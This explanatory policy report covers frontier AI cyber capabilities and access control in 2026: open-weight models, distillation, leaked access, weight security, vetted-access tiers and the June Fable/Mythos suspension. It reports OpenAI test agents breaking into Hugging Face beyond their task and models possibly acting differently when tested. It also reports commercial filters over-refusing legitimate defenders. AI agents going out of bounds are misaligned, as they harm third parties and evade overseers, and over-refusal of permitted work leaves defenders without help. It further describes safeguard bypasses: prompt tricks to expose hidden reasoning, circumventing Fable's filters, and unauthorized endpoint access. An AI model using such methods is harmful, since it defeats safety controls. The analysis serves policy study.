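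In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July, found it well behind the best closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and tries to build an exploit. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands they like. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

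K3 did better on The Last Ones, as the table shows. The dates are release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which is listed by its announcement date.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 11 | Not given |
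| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best closed models in the July comparison | Various | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The two assessments are compatible because one measures a delay in months and the other measures a difference in ability on a single date. K3's average in July was between Opus 4.6's in February and Mythos Preview's in April, so on this network K3 was between three and just over five months behind. Closed models improved so much in those months that K3 was more than 11 steps short of the best.

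The ExploitBench result fits this explanation too. Opus 4.6 had almost completely failed Anthropic's exploit test on Firefox. If Chrome was about as hard, a model at that February level would have scored close to zero. But a model that scores zero could be a month or two years away from success. K3 did make partial progress, scoring 32% overall against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder.

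For many attackers, K3's one completed run may matter more than its failures on Chrome. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and later released them under a custom licence.

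The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares K3 with versions of the American models that an outsider could get only by stealing them or defeating their filters. For a hostile user, the gap between K3 and the filtered public versions is smaller, and K3 might even be more useful.

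Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restriction no longer matters, because open models are already extremely useful for orchestrating attack tasks. The Last Ones supports this for badly defended networks. But ExploitBench suggests that access to the best closed models still mattered a great deal in July for an attacker who needed a new way into a well-maintained browser.

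### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, and it costs much less than building the same ability from scratch. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude.

The companies also wanted the reasoning behind Claude's answers. This reasoning is more useful than the answers alone for training another model, so Anthropic hides the raw text and returns only a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and had Claude turn them back into text. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before answering by adding an instruction to every request. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

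A large campaign is hard to hide if each account sends many requests. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as an ordinary customer might.

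Zhipu targeted cyber skills directly. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges and collected answers from another American company's model. They had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but abandoned it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says they then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

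Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Still, its account gives two reasons to think that the level of access affects how soon a substitute arrives. First, a rival has to query a model to learn from it, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. Second, filters on a public model give only partial protection. In Anthropic's research, a student model could gain dangerous cyber abilities from a teacher model's general reasoning, even when the transcripts contained little about cybersecurity.

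Restricting access to a model may therefore delay a substitute as well as deny attackers the model in the meantime. Nobody has measured the added delay. The open-weight lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Distillation could explain that, but so could better training methods or more computing power.

Distillation also has limits, which The Decoder suggests may explain why K3 did so poorly at exploits. A model trained on another model's successful transcripts may get little practice recovering from its own mistakes, and writing an exploit usually takes many failed attempts. The institutes did not test this explanation.

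### Resold, stolen and leaked access

An attacker can also use the American model itself through someone else's account. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but proxy services resell access there. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use login keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

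This route can take days rather than months. In one criminal case Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. State institutions use such channels too. In a 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 research projects linked to what it calls adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but they show that national restrictions do not keep state institutions off the service.

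A borrowed account still comes with the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude from a technician working with data from a Russian defence agency. The requests contained working credentials for a government database. Anthropic reviewed cyber misuse up to August and found none on Fable or Mythos, though it could have missed some.

A more direct method is to ask for access. A member of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked for access to Mythos and was refused, though the Chinese embassy denied this. Even if the report is accurate, the request is weak evidence of the Chinese government's plans, because a think-tank member may ask out of professional curiosity.

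Outsiders have already gained access to a model restricted to partners. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group in a private Discord channel began using it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address and got in through an outside contractor's environment. One member of the group worked for such a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

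In August, Anthropic's Risk Report described a different method for what may be the same episode. A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key, then used models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes, and nobody took the model's weights.

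Neither account links the users to a government. But if curious contractors could use the model for two weeks unnoticed, a state that had recruited one of them could probably have done the same.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security against such theft, based on the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

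| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the ratings. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* on the record that both are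 well below what they would need against China.

Anthropic had acknowledged in its August Risk Report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. It told the *Financial Times* that it had invested significantly in protecting its model weights and that the problem required companies and governments to work together. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

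The ratings describe how well the companies could resist a theft and are not evidence that one has happened. Even so, they weaken the case for restricting access as a defence against the strongest states, because a state can steal a model that the developer has never released. A short partner list might even make theft more attractive, since the model would be harder to get in other ways. Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks and give fewer employees access to the weights, which could slow their research.

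A stolen model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, and it falls behind as the developer's models improve. A big intelligence service can cope with both problems much more easily than a criminal gang can. If level 3 security works as intended, it also stops most gangs from stealing the weights. Narrow access may therefore hold back criminals and weaker states for months while giving much less protection against China or Russia.

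### Why attackers choose Chinese models

The operators of ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's models over American ones. One explanation is that restriction has failed because the substitutes are good enough. Most attackers still go after known weaknesses, and a cheap model can handle many of those. But price alone could also explain the choice. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run of its network attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker who runs hundreds of operations might choose DeepSeek even if Claude had no filters.

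The other explanation is that restriction works, and attackers settle for the models they can get. One ARTEX operator turned to more permissive Chinese models only after Opus 5.5's safeguards intervened, and Zhipu's researchers abandoned Fable for a similar reason. A weaker model may also be much less effective against a well-defended target, such as AISI's hardened network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed and newer models succeeded.

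Both explanations could be right, but for different targets. A weak model is enough to break into a neglected supplier portal, so restricting a better one does little to protect the supplier. The restriction may do more to protect a ministry with good defences, but failed attacks are less likely to appear in reports.

Investigators could separate the two effects by replaying real attacks. They have recovered transcripts in which ARTEX agents got stuck, so they could rebuild, say, 100 of the networks where this happened in a laboratory and let an unfiltered frontier model continue from the same point. If it got further in only five, the attackers had lost little by using DeepSeek, whereas 60 would mean that restriction had been denying them a great deal.

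The release of an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would be another test of whether weaker tools have been holding attackers back. If they have, break-ins at well-patched organisations should rise soon afterwards, and state-linked groups should adopt the model even if it costs more to run. If break-ins barely change, something else was limiting the attackers, such as a shortage of people to use what they steal. Defenders would have the model too, so investigators would need to compare organisations that used it to find and fix flaws with similar ones that did not.

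Black-market prices could also help. If attackers pay much more for a stolen account with relaxed cyber filters than for an ordinary one, they do not consider DeepSeek an adequate substitute. A low price would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that few attackers want such accounts or that thieves have plenty to sell.

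## Vetted access and whether it can separate defenders from attackers

A developer can let verified defenders do more with a model than the public can, a strategy that security researchers call differential access. If this works, defenders get most of the benefit while hostile groups have to use filtered models or weaker substitutes. But the two groups are hard to tell apart because they often send a model the same requests.

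### Three approaches to differential access

The table sets out three approaches, from most open to most restrictive.

| Approach | Suitable models | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk models | Opens the model to many users and helps defenders adopt it | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk models | Checks who users are and gives them different permissions | It is complicated to run and slows adoption |
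| Deny by Default | The highest-risk models, such as those that offer the attack capability of a leading state | Admits a few defenders under close supervision | Most defenders go without |

How much access a developer gives depends on what the model can do, which defenders would use it and what the developer wants to protect. The more dangerous the model, the stronger the evidence defenders must give that they can use it securely and that other people depend on their work. A developer might therefore give a model to a large cloud provider and refuse it to a small shop.

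Many people depend on hospitals and water companies, but these organisations often have few security staff and would struggle to meet strict access conditions. Instead of giving them direct access, the developer can let a more experienced organisation run the model for them, or offer them a narrower tool built on it.

Once open-weight models match a hosted model, restricting the hosted model mainly hurts defenders, so Promote Access becomes more attractive. Kimi K3 has weakened the case for restricting equally capable models, but not the case for restricting much stronger ones.

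### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations in April and added about 150 in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says those added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

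On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that gave vetted security teams looser filters on its Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This is closer to Manage Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the combined programme's three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
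|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, to test it |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

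An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

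Red Team Access requires a track record. A penetration-testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. In early December, these reviews were taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

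Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic tested how much the tiers change what a user can do (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges and five attempts at each, with the filters set as they would be for different users.

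| User's access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

An attacker admitted to Defense Access by mistake would therefore get much less help with these challenges than one admitted to Red Team Access. The tiers limit the damage from mistaken admissions as well as their number. But ten challenges are a small sample, and an attacker who disguised each step might be blocked less often. The test also doesn't measure how often the filters stop legitimate work, which Anthropic acknowledges happens in every tier.

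Anthropic also lets some organisations benefit from Mythos without approval for the programme. Business customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code and tracks repairs. Approved security firms can also apply to use Claude on behalf of clients, who see only the finished reports. These arrangements limit what people can do with the model rather than vetting who they are. A hostile customer could still scan open-source code for flaws, but would probably have to develop the exploits elsewhere.

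### One model in two versions

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is the public version and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. If the filter detects a request to write an exploit, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. An approved Mythos user gets the stronger model's answer, within the limits of their tier.

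The separation between the two versions therefore depends on the filters. Someone who gets past them gets at least part of what Mythos offers without stealing an account or weights. Broadening the filters to prevent this also blocks more honest users. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5 in June, so some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

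By November, Anthropic had loosened the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. The company gave only a percentage reduction, so the figure does not show how many defenders the filters still obstruct.

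How much defenders lose without Mythos depends on their work. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. Opus would still be very useful for finding flaws in one's own code, which requires no special approval. Both models may find known flaws more easily than new ones, because their training data could include descriptions of the known ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

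Vetted access matters more for penetration testing than for ordinary code review, because a penetration tester needs to show that an attack works. Attackers most want help with the same task, so a vetting mistake is more harmful there.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI started with a larger and more varied group of defenders. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited programme for partners, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it began expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

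Approval relaxed the filters but did not remove them. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* notes that the programme still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on systems that users had no permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August many defenders were still facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

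That month OpenAI divided access into two tiers under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for work such as code review, malware analysis and testing patches. OpenAI recommends that most of them start with this tier. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including exploit development.

GPT-6 Astra made the difference between public and vetted access more important. Axios reports that in August OpenAI delayed the model's release after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. When OpenAI unveiled Astra in September, it called it the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity rating in its risk framework. Given suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.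 Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring. The public version also refuses some cybersecurity requests.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security work, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to give the rest of the tier access over the following weeks. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target.

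Astra, which the public can use with filters, therefore scored much higher than the previous model reserved for vetted users, and within about six percentage points of GPT-6 Cyber. As with Fable and Mythos, public and vetted users differ mainly in what they are allowed to do, so the public filters have to work even if OpenAI vets every Daybreak customer perfectly.

### The companies' stated positions

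OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says advanced capabilities "should reach defenders broadly, but access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In August the company said its aim was to give trusted defenders everywhere these models before attackers deploy offensive AI at scale. Both OpenAI's argument for speed and Anthropic's argument for caution rest on the expectation that hostile groups will soon have similar models.

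Anthropic concluded that the most important software should get help first. "Cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner," it said in a statement quoted by IDM. It hoped Glasswing would push institutions to change how they work before such models arrived. It gave priority to critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and safety testers as Glasswing's next members, and planned a verification programme for a broader range of organisations.

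The two companies' practices had become much more alike by December. Both offer the public a filtered model, give approved defenders looser filters and keep the most permissive access for a small group. Anthropic now expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for its lowest tier. OpenAI had objected in April to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, but it released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of customers it had approved.

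Anthropic and OpenAI still differ over some of the people in between. An independent researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, however good their record. The companies also gave access to different groups first. Anthropic started with its partners, so many other defenders had to wait while the partners worked. OpenAI's first group included many people it knew little about, so it had to rely on automated checks for them.

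### A base-rate example

Attackers are rare among applicants, so vetting has the same false-alarm problem as searching usage records for misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people and organisations apply and 50 are state-linked. Vetting stops 90% of the state-linked applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Five attackers then get access, about 5,000 defenders are refused, and only about one in 112 refused applicants is an attacker.

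A stricter check might stop 98% of attackers but refuse 20% of defenders. It would let in one attacker and refuse about 20,000 defenders. Compared with the looser check, it would stop four more attackers and refuse another 15,000 defenders.

The 90% figure also overstates the protection against a determined state. If all 50 work for the same intelligence service and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the service has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of getting at least one account. The check still has some value, because the service can do less with five accounts than with 50, particularly if the developer limits how much each one can use the model.

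The attackers who pass vetting are also likely to be the best prepared. An intelligence service could register a testing firm, wait a year, hire two certified testers and do real work for clients. That could satisfy Anthropic's published conditions for a small firm, provided the service did this from a country where Anthropic offers Claude. A criminal gang that wanted access next week would find these conditions much harder to meet.

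Monitoring gives the developer another chance to catch the attackers it admitted. Suppose monitoring identifies 80% of them at the end of their first month and wrongly flags 1% of defenders. The developer might then use a less strict entry check, which stops 80% of attackers and wrongly refuses only 1% of defenders. In the table, an attacker-month means one attacker with access for one month.

| | Strict check alone | Strict check and monitoring | Easier check and monitoring |
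|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Defenders refused | About 5,000 | About 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| Defenders wrongly flagged later | None | About 950 | About 990 |
| Attackers left after a month | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacker-months in the first year | 60 | 16 | 32 |

The easier check with monitoring admits about 4,000 more defenders than the strict check alone, and it nearly halves the attackers' time with the model. Investigators would have to examine about 1,000 flagged accounts, which is feasible for a large company. Cutting off every flagged account automatically would remove many of the added defenders.

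This assumes that every month of access does equal harm. An attacker who expects to lose the account will start with the most valuable targets and save the exploits. If all the harm comes in the first month, monitoring prevents none of it, and the easier check doubles the damage. Catching attackers quickly may therefore matter more than eventually catching a larger share of them.

Vetted programmes make misuse easier to detect in one respect, because users have told the developer what they do. A hospital's security team would look suspicious if it started scanning a foreign ministry. A penetration-testing firm with clients in many countries is harder to judge, since it regularly takes on new targets. GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards include checks on whether the model's actions match a user's authorisation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security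 Teams*.

Privacy rules leave gaps in monitoring for misuse. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt and can use the programme with no retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the records in cloud storage they control. That would suit a bank that cannot send sensitive data to an AI company, provided the safeguards can still detect a stolen account.

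### The Hugging Face response

When intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's incident responders asked commercial models for help, but the models' filters blocked their requests. The responders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

Incident responders often need a model to explain an attacker's commands or reverse-engineer malware, and both requests can look like preparations for an attack. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue now cover this work, but they help only organisations approved before they need access. Even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, an organisation that applies during an intrusion could be without access during the most important hours.

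Filters can force a defender to look for another model during an emergency. The open-weight substitute that makes restriction less effective against attackers also made it less of a hindrance to Hugging Face. This supports keeping capable open-weight models available, or at least approving likely victims for access in advance. It is weak evidence for giving the public an unfiltered frontier model, because the responders found an older, less capable one useful.

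The intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, looking for answers to their assigned task. The company had not released the model involved, so no check on outside customers would have prevented the harm. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI remains concerned, however, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

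### Defenders who are left out

Small firms, open-source maintainers and foreign organisations had little chance of joining Glasswing at first. According to Axios, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months after its launch. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a few Indian organisations gained access in June and that Anthropic did not name them.

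The programmes now address part of this objection. Maintainers and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic's scanning service sends results to maintainers who do not use Mythos themselves. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. The training and support matter because a small water company may have nobody who can use the model.

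Foreign defenders have also gained access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and says that Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, which CERT Polska confirmed stopped the attacks it had seen. Any owner of an affected router could benefit by installing the update, without access to a model.

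But a national agency can't examine every bank's internal systems. A foreign bank can apply for the lower tiers itself, but it may need Specialized Access to test its links to an interbank payment network. Its application would then go to a private American company that consults the US government. Approved customers can also lose access, as happened in June when a White House directive led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for everyone.

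The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* also reports that some researchers inside OpenAI's programme say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic's test of its own tiers shows how this could happen. With Defense Access, Opus 5.5 completed four of 50 attempts, so a much weaker model with no filters would do better if it completed five. Such limits will be a problem for defenders who have to prove that an attack works, though they may not affect those who only need to find and patch flaws.

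### Companies as gatekeepers

Selective access also gives AI companies a say in who can compete in the security business. Axios argued in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security vendors wanted the models for their own products, and those without access could end up with much worse products than their rivals. The AI companies also earn money from the customers they approve, so they have a reason to favour large ones.

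Anthropic's published criteria make its choices easier to predict and challenge. A small testing firm can now see what evidence it needs, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. The company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs some freedom to act quickly against an attacker, but the same discretion lets it restrict an honest customer whose account looks suspicious.

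If a government decided who gets access, the decision would be more accountable in some countries, but not to foreign applicants. An independent body could hear appeals from both domestic and foreign applicants, though it would need to see sensitive evidence about attackers. An appeal could also delay help in an emergency unless the applicant kept limited access in the meantime.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue that access controls fail once models become widely available, because gated models can leak and other people can reproduce them. They want defenders to develop hacking agents in audited test environments and use the findings to build agents that can only defend. This would still restrict who gets the hacking agents, but the purpose would be to prepare for attackers who will eventually have equivalent tools.

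### More members and more ways in

Every organisation that joins a programme brings employees, contractors and computers that an attacker could target. Suppose each member independently has a 0.5% chance a year, an invented figure, of letting an intruder use its access unnoticed. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then 22% with 50 members, 63% with 200 and over 99% with 1,000. To keep the risk with 200 members as low as it was with 50, each member's chance would have to fall to about a quarter of what it was.

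This explains why both companies tightened account security as they admitted more people. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts on 1 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved networks by default, so a stolen API key is much less useful elsewhere. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires company-controlled devices and background checks. These measures make stolen passwords less useful, but an approved employee secretly working for a hostile state could pass all of them.

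Developers can also limit how many people in each member organisation have access. Anthropic advises organisations to give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work the Red Team tier still blocks. A Red Team or Specialized customer that exceeds its user limit through Claude Console, Anthropic's service for API customers, loses its special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

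A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can close it, but only once someone notices the misuse. It took about two weeks for anyone to notice that contractors were using Mythos Preview without permission.

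## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided that the danger from foreign users justified an order that took a widely released model off the market. Anthropic withdrew two versions of the model three days after releasing them: Claude Fable 5, which the public could use with strong filters, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer filters.

### The White House's objections in April

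Officials had wanted to limit access since the spring. In April Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House opposed the plan. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that officials were concerned about security and that some doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the added organisations without hampering the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) cites an administration official who confirmed the opposition.

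The security concern had some basis, since outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission from the day Anthropic announced it. The concern about computing power had little to do with hostile states. If capacity is scarce, giving water companies access leaves less for federal agencies. But those agencies were not ready to use all the capacity they could get. In June, their technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain the model or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

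The group that Anthropic added in June was roughly twice as large as the one it had proposed in April.

### From release to withdrawal and back

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on the release of advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The government learned of their report.

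Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

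| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

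### The danger and the legal power

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes.

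The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce require one company to get an export licence, immediately and without public consultation. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce require licences where the risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries is unacceptable. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither fit the order well. The first concerns particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, cites three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which Commerce took the opposite view of remote access to software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export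 controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could argue that access to Fable gives away technology because it lets rivals distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thought the legal framework at least plausible. He argued that answers that help someone build attack tools might count as controlled technology, but that the government would then have to show that Fable's filters were inadequate to justify a ban on all foreign access. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a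 week later.

The government has not disclosed the technical evaluation behind the order, the military-intelligence use it feared, or any evidence that a foreign service had tried the bypass. The letter became public because Bloomberg obtained it. On the day of the order, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published an 18 June letter asking Commerce for the order's factual basis and the technical evaluation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

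### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

The order restricted access by nationality. It barred a French engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa, for example, but not an American colleague. Anthropic could block connections from particular countries, but it had no reliable way to check people's nationality as they used the service. Because the order also took effect immediately, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff too, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filters.

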